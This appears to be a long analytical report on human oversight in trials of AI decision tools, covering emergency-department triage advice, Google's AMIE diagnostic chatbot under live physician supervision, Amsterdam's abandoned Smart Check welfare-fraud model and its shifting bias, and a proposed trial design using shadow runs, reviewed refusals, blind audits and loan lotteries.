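A nurse who followed the tool every time would only match it. The high-agreement nurses did better than the tool because their few overrides corrected more mistakes than they added, as at the invented lender C in the previous section. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these nurses may have been better clinicians, who would have sorted patients well without any advice. Ordering the other nurses to agree more often would at best bring their results closer to the tool's, and would also suppress any good overrides they make.

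*AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, from the New York health system Mount Sinai, describes a study that compared an AI model with more than 500 nurses in predicting at triage whether each patient would need admission. Across 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the model 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the results.

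That result seems to conflict with the good overrides of the high-agreement nurses, but the tasks differed. Whether a patient will need a bed depends largely on age and medical history, which a model can use, while a nurse's view of the patient probably matters more in judging immediate danger. The New York comparison also measured two sets of predictions, not how nurses respond to advice.

### What a comparison of before and after cannot prove

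Patients who arrived in the 180 days before the launch came in the opposite half of the year from those who arrived in the 180 days after it. For a launch in May 2021, the earlier period runs from November to May and the later one from May to November. Respiratory infections are more common in winter, and that winter there was also a wave of COVID-19. A launch in April 2023 also puts winter in the earlier period and summer in the later one.

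A summer drop in seriously ill patients could by itself raise the share of patients at levels 4 and 5. However, the number of patients at those levels rose by 12,366 between the periods, while total visits rose by 7,840. Even if every additional visit was a mild case, at least 4,526 of the increase remains unexplained. The tool's different rule for the lower levels is a likely cause, although a milder mix of patients overall could have contributed.

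The staggered launches make a single coincidence, such as the end of one COVID-19 wave, less likely to explain the results at all three departments, but a cause that recurs every year could still explain them. Statistical adjustment also helps, but only for measured differences, and Levin and colleagues concede that unmeasured ones may remain.

The growth in visits is the weakest part of the case. Levin and colleagues argue that shorter stays made room for nearly 10% more patients. If people had previously been giving up because the departments were full, the share who left early should have fallen clearly, but the paper's counts imply that it fell only from 2.3% to 2.2%. Ambulances that used to go elsewhere might account for some of the increase, but so might people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased.

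This matters because the extra visits produce most of the tool's estimated value. Levin and colleagues calculate that a hospital could pay up to $66 per visit for a tool that shortens stays by 5%, if the time saved lets the hospital treat more patients. If the number of patients stays the same, the figure drops to $8. Levin and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result, since four of the eight list Danaher, a medical technology group, or its subsidiary Radiometer as an employer.

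The hospitals could have learned more at little extra cost by switching the advice on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Each department would then have had weeks with and without advice in every season. Nurses would have worked without the tool in some weeks, but before the study nobody knew whether it helped them.

### How nurses in Shanghai received the advice

Researchers seldom ask nurses what they think of triage AI. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a review of six studies from Asia and Europe, found little information on whether staff accepted the systems.

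Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai that were piloting the same triage system. The system recommends one of four triage levels based on a patient's vital signs and main complaints, and the nurse makes the final decision. Of the 196 eligible nurses, 162 returned usable answers between June and August 2025. All had used the system for at least three months.

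The nurses rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three factors were associated with a favourable attitude to the system. The strongest was how well it fitted their work, with a coefficient of 0.48. Nurses who rated the fit one standard deviation higher tended to rate the system about half a standard deviation higher, with the other two factors held constant. The coefficient was 0.40 for psychological safety, which here meant feeling able to use, question or override the advice without fear of blame, and 0.39 for clear explanations.

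Nurses who found the AI's explanations clear were hardly more likely than other nurses to feel safe from blame. A hospital that improves the explanations should therefore not expect nurses to override the AI more readily as a result. Nurses may also need a written assurance that they won't be punished if an override made in good faith turns out badly.

Fear of errors and legal trouble may have made nurses who liked the system less willing to keep using it, but this effect was small and could be due to chance. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a Chinese interview study, nurses had 3 to 5 minutes to assess a patient and only a vague idea of what they would be responsible for when an AI took part.

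Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions at one point in time and did not count overrides. A nurse who likes a system and plans to keep using it might also follow it when it is wrong. The survey is still useful to organisers because, in this group, nurses who felt free to overrule the AI liked it more.

### A physician watching every conversation

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, is a Google chatbot for medical conversations. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

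AMIE took histories from patients who already had an urgent appointment, up to five days before the visit, but did not assign triage levels. In a typed chat, it asked patients about their symptoms, summarised the history so that they could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their physician.

The clinic's staff had already checked that none of the patients needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants had to speak English and use a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. Of 114 people who began, 100 finished. Twelve did not finish because of technical faults or departures from the protocol. The other two had passed the screening because their records gave a different reason for the visit, but during the chat they turned out to be pregnant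 or to want help with their mental health.

One of seven specially trained physicians watched each chat live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to step in if any of four things happened:

- The patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI caused the patient serious distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

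The third condition leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgement, which is sensible because nobody could list every dangerous thing a chatbot might write. These conditions ended a single conversation, while a stopping rule would end or pause the whole trial. The researchers had planned one pause in recruitment, after the first ten patients. They read all the transcripts before resuming and did not change the protocol.

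AMIE's messages reached the patient without anyone approving them, so the chat was an automatic trial under observation. A supervisor could stop the chat but could not take back a message the patient had already read. The debrief therefore mattered as much as the power to stop. As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same video call and corrected any errors.

The physician or nurse practitioner who later saw the patient was always someone other than the supervisor. This clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses, and made all treatment decisions. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to either side.

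This handover was less reliable than the live supervision. Clinicians returned surveys on 60 visits, and in 16 they had not had a chance to read the material. Organisers can't count a second reviewer as a safeguard if about a quarter of the files go unread. In the other 44 visits, clinicians found the material helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once.

### What AMIE got right and where physicians did better

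No supervisor stopped a conversation, but in three cases the supervisor added something. One asked more questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two additions concerned emergencies, where a patient at home would most need correct advice.

Two patients did not attend their appointments, and neither came to harm. For the other 98, three physicians read the medical records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of suggestions had included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients and at the top for 55.

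These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. But AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

A panel of physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, without being told which was which. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

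This is partly because the clinicians could examine the patient, open the medical records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. With less information, AMIE kept more diagnoses open, which leads to more tests. The concealment was also imperfect. The panel offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equally safe.

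### How much risk is compatible with no stops

Zero stops in 100 conversations does not mean zero risk. Let p be the true share of conversations that a supervisor would have to stop. The chance that one conversation passes without a stop is 1 − p, so the chance that 100 in a row do is (1 − p)^100. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

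Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. When an event does not occur in n independent cases, the upper limit of its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

The true rate of stops may be far lower than 3%, but the study was too small to show this. If the rate were 1%, 100 conversations would still pass without a stop 37% of the time. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and a rate of 3% would mean about 44 stops if every patient used AMIE. Organisers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000. The review after ten patients could detect only very common faults, since ten good conversations are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

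Two features of the trial weaken the 3% limit. About halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Each version was therefore used in only about 50 conversations, which raises the limit to about 6% for each. The calculation also assumes that supervisors noticed every dangerous conversation. If they noticed only half, the limit for dangerous conversations also doubles.

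The limit also covers only patients like those in the study, who behaved well under observation and did not need emergency care. Nobody has tested whether AMIE at this clinic would send a patient with a developing stroke to hospital in time.

### Which safeguard could outlast the trial

| | Nurse who receives triage advice | Physician who watches the chat |
|---|---|---|
| When the human can act | Before the level takes effect | During the chat, in the debrief, and at the visit up to five days later |
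| Time for each decision | A few minutes | Seconds to stop a chat, longer to correct it |
| Extra staff | None | One physician for every conversation |
| After the trial | Can continue as part of normal work | Too expensive for routine use |

Live supervision gave AMIE's patients stronger protection, because the physician had no other task and could follow every sentence. But it took up a physician's time during a chat that was preparation for a visit with another clinician. If each chat and debrief took half an hour, supervising all 1,452 urgent visits would have taken 726 hours, which would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to relieve a physician shortage.

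Supervisors might also become less attentive. In the trial, each watched about 14 conversations on average. A full-time supervisor could watch hundreds without having to stop one, and automation bias grows under those conditions. This is less of a risk for a triage nurse, who has to assess every patient and enter a level herself, but on a crowded night accepting the level on the screen is quickest.

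Other services use forms of supervision that take less of a physician's time. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. In an earlier AMIE study with simulated patients, the chatbot only took the history and sent its diagnoses and plan to a physician, so no advice reached a patient without approval. Under this second arrangement, patients don't get an immediate answer, but the physician has real power to overrule the AI and can handle several patients in turn.

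How long a physician's review can safely wait depends on the patient. Someone with a sore knee loses little if a physician reads the transcript the next morning, but that may be too late for someone with chest pain. A service without live supervision therefore needs a way to send urgent cases to emergency care during the chat.

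## Amsterdam's pilot of a model for screening welfare applications

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. In 2023, the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, could not rule out that it discriminated, and abandoned it.

The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals for each group. MIT Technology Review's account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), adds interviews with the people who built the model and those who opposed it.

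### What the model predicted

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city.

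The city wanted the model to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects a score. It used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if its score was above 0.56.

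The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model could learn the same bias. The data also covered only people the city had chosen to investigate, so they were not a representative sample of applications.

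### The bias found before launch

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The share has two components:

Share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of those flags that are wrong

For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| | Flagged | Flags that were wrong | Wrongly flagged |
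|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationals | 34.6% | 39.6% | 13.7% |
| Other nationals | 53.0% | 33.3% | 17.7% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by the city's measure, but its flags on Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrong, so by that measure it was unfair to them. Closing the gap on the city's measure could widen the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, depending on how the city did it. If the model had still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, about 26% of its flags on them would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. If it had instead flagged only about 41% of non-Dutch applicants, with a third of those flags still wrong, the first gap would have closed and the second would have stayed the same.

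In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

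To correct the model, the analysts reweighted its training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

Weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

In an invented example, 20% of past cases concern non-Western nationals, 50% of all cases are investigation-worthy, and 12% are both. Each case in that 12% gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.12, or about 0.83. Investigation-worthy cases among Western nationals get a weight above 1. After weighting, Western and non-Western nationals have the same rate of investigation-worthy cases, so the model is less likely to use facts associated with migration as signs that a case needs investigation.

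The correction almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it did not help men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The journalists later discovered the bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

Ionescu and colleagues found similar side effects in simulations. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between two groups partly by making the model miss more cases in the group where cases were more common. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an organiser who checked only accuracy would not notice. They were mainly concerned with healthcare, where a missed case can deprive someone of treatment. In a fraud check, a missed case spares someone an investigation, and the extra burden falls on the people the model now flags more readily.

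### How the pilot worked

Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, dates the pilot from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The pilot covered all incoming applications, so applicants could not apply without being screened by the model. The EU's consent rules for such tests did not yet apply.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, staff received the model's label and could see which data had led to it. An enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third, in the income department, decided whether to grant the benefit. Income staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The city trained employees to use the model's output and gave them instructions intended to limit automation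 bias.

This was therefore an advisory trial in which reviewers could override the model in both directions. It is less clear whether caseworkers also screened the applications independently. MIT Technology Review reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. The register fits the second account better, because it describes employees checking the model's labels. Without independent screening, the city could not tell which applicants a caseworker would have left alone.

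Before the pilot, the city chose its fairness measure and set four goals: to detect more unlawful applications, reduce the share of false alarms, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. These goals were a sensible start, but they included no numerical limits, such as a gap between groups at which the city would pause the pilot.

### How live results differed from earlier tests

The direction of the bias changed when the model moved to live applications.

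| Who made the assessment | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal for nationality, but it does not readily explain the reversal for sex, because the city had corrected only for nationality.

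Chance might also explain why women in the pilot were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. The rate for women would then be 12.2%, and the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large bias but could not reliably measure a moderate one.

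The investigators who decided which flags were wrong could also have influenced the result. If they found problems more readily in migrants' files, the model's flags on migrants would look more accurate than they were, and its flags on Dutch nationals would look worse by comparison.

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter:

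Corrected odds = odds implied by the score × (odds in live use / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases warranted investigation, compared with 7% of live applications (roughly the share caseworkers used to flag), the odds have to be multiplied by 0.075 to correct for the difference. That gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of 9%. Under these assumptions, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation. The true rate may differ from 7%, but the city could have checked the cut-off before using it on real applications.

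Accounts conflict on how well the model performed overall. Internal tests before launch suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model still appeared to do better than the old method in the pilot, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while flagged applications were about as likely as before to deserve one. If the model had replaced the old screening, both comparisons rely on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. The pilot therefore gives little evidence that the model was better and only modest evidence that it was no better.

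### Why the city ended the project

Some of the team wanted to continue the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. He argued that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

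Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. He later told the city council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify". The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

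Even a much larger pilot would leave some margin of error, so certainty is an impossible standard, and the caseworkers would not have met it either. A city that wants to know whether to continue has to decide beforehand how large a gap it will tolerate and how many cases it needs to detect one.

### Whether the pilot was a success

The city and its supporters thought the pilot served its purpose. De Koning valued the willingness to find out whether the model worked rather than assume it did, and the city abandoned the model when the results were disappointing. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, partly supports this view. She points out that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, so tests on stored data can't guarantee that a model will be fair.

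But the city could have learned much of this without letting the model affect anyone. After correcting the model, the city could have done a shadow run, scoring new applications without using the scores while caseworkers continued to screen them. This would have revealed the excess of flags, and experts could have re-examined the files as they did in 2022. The city could also have compared the model directly with its caseworkers. It would still have needed a live trial to learn how staff responded to the labels, but only if the model had passed the shadow run.

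The decision to stop also came too late to protect the applicants in the pilot. According to the register, the model went out of use in September, two months before Groot Wassink's announcement. By then, the applicants it had flagged had already gone through whatever checks followed, so ending the project could spare only future applicants.

Critics objected to the model's purpose as well as its errors. In March 2022, two months before the city's test showed that the model was biased against migrants and men, the Participation Council called for an end to the project. The council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, considered using so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried about discrimination and a lack of democratic control.

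The council had reason to worry. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, many of them migrants or the children of migrants. In 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled against the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the law failed to strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. A low error rate would not settle whether the state should use such a system at all.

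The main weakness of the critics' position is that Amsterdam replaced the model with caseworkers whose earlier decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that returning to this process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old system discriminates. But the city can examine and correct its caseworkers' decisions without using a model. It promised a report on their biases, then postponed it several times.

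### Who should decide whether a trial begins

Amsterdam took more care to limit harm and stop the pilot if the results were bad than to settle disputes about its purpose. Those safeguards are most of what organisers need if a trial is justified whenever it might reveal a better method. But if its purpose is in dispute, somebody has to settle that before the first applicant enters the trial.

The city took some of the Participation Council's advice, removing age from the model and reducing the number of variables, but it rejected the advice to stop. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council without asking it to vote.

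Open Research Amsterdam nevertheless describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development. Pandey and Saxena (2026) criticise this kind of participation in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They studied 22 documents on three US projects, including the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, and concluded that public bodies tend to record comments that fit their procedures and filter out calls not to use a system. Their argument only partly fits Amsterdam, because the city published its clients' call to stop. But the city acted on the objections it could address by changing the model, and went ahead with the project despite that call.

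Giving a clients' council a veto would protect applicants from unwanted trials, but it could also block a tool that might treat them better than caseworkers do. De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check. A reasonable compromise would be for the city to answer the clients' objections in writing and let elected members vote before the trial. They would decide whether the possible benefit justified testing the tool on people who depend on welfare and can hardly avoid the test by applying elsewhere.

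### What the city owed people it wrongly flagged

Applicants who were wrongly flagged did not automatically lose their benefit. An enforcement employee might dismiss the flag after reading the file, and the applicant may then have lost nothing. Others may have had to hand over bank statements or wait longer for money they needed for rent. Open Research Amsterdam's account of the project's outcome covers the evaluation and the political decision but does not mention any follow-up with wrongly flagged applicants.

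The city has a duty to the applicants who were wrongly flagged, on either reading of the pilot. If the city learned something valuable from the trial, these applicants bore part of the burden of producing that knowledge. If the trial should never have begun, the city exposed them to a risk without a good enough reason. It should at least tell them that a model selected them, explain why, pay any delayed benefit at once and compensate them for costs such as late-payment charges.

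The city should also remove the mistaken suspicion from the files that staff use for later decisions. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that a withdrawn system's outputs can remain in an organisation's records and distort how it classifies people in future. This matters particularly in welfare because someone the model wrongly flagged in 2023 may have to apply again. The city can keep a separate, restricted copy for auditors to preserve evidence of what went wrong.

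## What the trials share, where they differ, and a design that follows

Amsterdam began its welfare pilot without setting a numerical limit for pausing it. Other trials also had gaps, often different ones. The table compares eight trials. "Refusal" here means any decision that can leave someone worse off, such as a low priority, a fraud flag or a decision not to investigate a report about a child.

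| Trial | Who decided | What the reviewer knew independently | Time to override | Could a refusal be reversed? | Whose outcomes were measured | What could stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre interviews | A recruiter | The interview recording and test scores | Days, though the AI gave no verdict | In principle, as posts kept opening | Offers for everyone, retention for those hired | No fixed rule known |
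| Developer job at micro1 | Recruiters guided by an AI pass mark, then an interviewer | The résumé | No set limit, but thousands of files | No route known | 70 finalists, plus later jobs for some others | No fixed rule known |
| US car loans | A machine or an underwriter | Nobody reviewed the machine | None | No, but other lenders were bidding | Borrowers only | No fixed rule known |
| Suppliers' credit slider | Credit staff | Their own dealings with the customer | Until they set the credit line | Yes, by raising the line later | Customers, for two months | No fixed rule known |
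| Colorado child protection | A team of about five | The new allegation | Until the team chose whether to investigate | Yes, if someone reported the family again | All the children, through hospital records | No fixed rule known |
| Three US emergency departments | The nurse | How the patient looked | A few minutes | The level yes, the waiting time no | All patients, but not after they went home | No fixed rule known |
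| Boston medical chatbot | The AI wrote to patients, clinicians decided on care | The patient's video, later an examination | Seconds | A physician corrected errors after the chat | 98 patients, eight weeks later | Conditions for ending a chat, and a planned pause after ten patients |
| Amsterdam welfare model | Enforcement staff, then income staff | The application file | Until an investigation began | A flag yes, a delay no | Applicants the city investigated | The city government, with no numerical limit |

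In every trial except the car-loan experiment, a person could depart from the AI's output or correct it. The micro1 trial shows that this power can have little effect. In the July 2025 version of *Better Together*, recruiters chose only from applicants who had passed the AI interview. In the latest version, the platform forwarded every applicant and used the pass mark only as a label, but recruiters still concentrated on those who had passed and seldom opened the recordings linked to the AI's reports. On this account, recruiters' habits made most rejections automatic, although the platform's design did not require it. With more than 25,000 applicants on the AI-interview route, recruiters could hardly have read every file.

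Missing outcomes were a smaller problem in Colorado than in the lending trials, because a hospital records an injury whether or not anyone has investigated the family.

### How quickly a decision becomes final

A triage level takes effect as soon as the patient starts waiting, and lost time cannot be recovered. But the hospital often learns within hours or days whether the level was wrong.

Lending works the other way round. A lender can usually reopen a refusal a week later and offer the same loan, but it may need two years to learn whether the borrowers it accepted will repay. An approval is also harder to undo than a refusal, because the borrower may have spent the money.

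In hiring, a refusal becomes final when someone else accepts the last available job. The employer chooses when to offer that job, and then needs months to find out how well the new employee works.

A lender can't wait for repayment data before deciding whether a trial is safe, so it needs another way to check the decisions while the trial is running.

To illustrate the costs, suppose a lender receives 100 applications a day and tests a new model for 20 working days. The model recommends refusing 30 applicants a day, or 600 in all, and approvals take effect automatically.

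### Starting with a shadow run

The lender begins with a ten-day shadow run to check whether the model would refuse about 30 in 100 applications, whether that share differs between groups, and whether live data arrive in the format the model expects. Rereading 60 files on which the model and the staff disagree would take 12 hours, at 12 minutes each, but the two-week delay is the larger drawback.

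Hospitals have published much of the research on shadow runs, but *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Some of the trials in that review used measures with no clinical value, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Melissa McCradden leads CANAIRI, a project that is developing guidance, and she wants hospitals to be required to complete a shadow run before they adopt an AI tool. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. A tool that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients or equipment.

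Until formal guidance exists, organisers can adapt the questions that Kwong and colleagues drew up after their shadow run in Toronto. The questions cover whether the data, patients or clinical practice have changed since training, which groups the tool helps or harms, how much time it takes, and whether staff and patients accept it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal. A lender could test files with missing income or two people under one name.

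Checking how well a model works for a group requires enough cases from that group. In the second Toronto run, the corrected model caught all six obstructed kidneys among the girls. But if the six cases were independent, a model that catches only 61% of obstructed kidneys would also catch all six about 5% of the time. The organisers can run the test for longer, or report that they don't yet know how well the model works for girls.

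A shadow run suits all three fields. In triage, the organisers must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden score points to a danger the nurse has missed. They should tell the nurse, even though this spoils the comparison for that patient.

### Holding refusals until a person has read the file

During the trial, the lender sends no refusal until a reviewer has read the application. At 12 minutes each, 30 refusals a day take 6 hours of reviewer time, or 120 hours over the trial. Applicants wait perhaps a day longer for an answer.

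Suppose 10% of the 600 refusals, or 60, are wrong, meaning the file shows the applicant met the lender's own standards. If reviewers catch half of these errors and overturn no correct refusals, 30 people get their loan and 30 stay wrongly refused. The lender spends four hours on review for each person it helps.

A short call to the applicant about an odd entry would probably catch more errors than another 12 minutes with the same file.

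micro1's experience suggests that the review also has to be compulsory. In the company's other experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to evaluate every application in detail. An employer with thousands of applicants may have to close applications earlier or run the trial on only some of its vacancies. It must also hold back its offers until the review is complete.

This step does not work in triage, because a patient whose level is on hold is already waiting. A hospital can instead let the AI raise a patient's priority at once but require a nurse to confirm any reduction. This takes some of the nurse's attention, and other patients wait longer if the AI raises the priority of too many people.

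### Finding out what the reviewers add

To find out whether reviewers judge files themselves or follow the model, the lender hides the output for a random sample of files until the reviewer has recorded her decision. She then sees the output and can change her mind.

The sample must include applications the model approved, because otherwise the reviewer would know that every file was a refusal. With five refusals and five approvals a day, the lender would review 100 extra approved files, which takes about 20 hours. Suppose reviewers approve 11 of the 100 refusals before seeing the model's output, but only 5 after seeing it. The output changed six decisions, and the lender can examine those files to see whether the changes were for the better.

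Using this procedure on a sample of files is better than using it on every file, because people who have committed to a decision may defend it against good advice. In triage, the extra step takes only seconds if the nurse enters a triage level before the recommendation appears, but it is unsuitable for patients who need treatment at once.

The reviewers' first judgements can also be wrong, so the lender needs a blind second review. Someone who knows neither the model's output nor the first reviewer's decision reads a random 60 of the 600 files the model marked for refusal. The sample includes cases the first reviewer overturned, so the audit measures the model's errors as well as the reviewers'. The audit takes 12 hours, or 24 if the lender mixes in 60 approved applications to hide which ones the model marked.

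On average, the audit would find six wrong refusals, three of which the first reviewers would already have caught. If the lender holds the letters until the audit is complete, the other three people also get their loans, so 27 people stay wrongly refused instead of 30.

Six errors are far too few to measure how good the reviewers are. The lender should test them by planting errors in invented files, and use the audit of real files to monitor the model.

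An employer can use a blind second review in the same way before it makes any offers. In an emergency department, a second nurse could assess some patients within minutes, but only if this takes nobody away from urgent care. Reading records at the end of the shift takes fewer resources, but it comes too late to help those patients, and the reviewer can't see how they looked.

### Accepting some people below the cut-off

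A blind audit can show that the lender misapplied its standards, but not that the standards themselves are too strict. To test the standards, the lender has to lend to some people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

The cost depends heavily on how applicants are chosen. Kozodoi and colleagues report that when Monedo, the lender formerly called Kreditech, approved applicants at random regardless of risk, 66% of them fell at least three months behind on their payments.

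In *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011), Karlan and Zinman limited the lottery to borderline cases. They worked with a bank near Manila that scored small-business owners from 0 to 100. The bank's software refused everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. It approved the rest by lottery, with a 60% chance for the lower scores and 85% for the higher ones. A third of the resulting loans were late at some point, but the bank wrote off only 7.4%. The two lenders' customers and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but excluding the riskiest applicants is a sensible way to limit the harm.

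Known chances also make the calculation simple. The lender divides the number of accepted people who repay by their chance of acceptance:

Estimated number who would repay = number who repaid / chance of acceptance

Suppose 200 of the invented lender's 600 refusals are just below the cut-off, and it gives each of them a 15% chance of a loan. It makes about 30 loans, and 24 borrowers repay. The lender would estimate that 24 / 0.15 = 160 of the 200 would repay, or 80%. With only 30 loans, the true share could be from about 63% to 90%. A lender that breaks even at 80% would not know whether to lower its cut-off, so it would have to continue the lottery after the 20 days.

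In Manila, the lender also refused 329 people by lottery, some of whom had an 85% chance of approval. Neither they nor the loan officers knew about the lottery. The invented lender should use a lottery only to approve applicants it would otherwise refuse, so that nobody loses a loan because of it. It should tell applicants about the lottery and cap each loan.

Karlan and Zinman also surveyed applicants with and without loans 11 to 22 months later, and 70% responded. People assigned a loan could cope better with risk, but they ran slightly fewer businesses, employed fewer people and reported slightly lower well-being. So a repaid loan is not always good for the borrower, and the lender should ask about hardship as well as count missed payments.

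Lenders that can't or won't run a lottery can look at how refused applicants manage other debts, as *How Costly is Noise?* did 24 months after the application. They can also estimate the missing outcomes from existing scores. Kozodoi and colleagues tried this on Monedo's data. Testing on accepted customers alone gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12, and including estimated outcomes for refused applicants cut the error to about 0.01. But good reviewers override a model when they have information it lacks, and in the simulations such overrides made the method less accurate.

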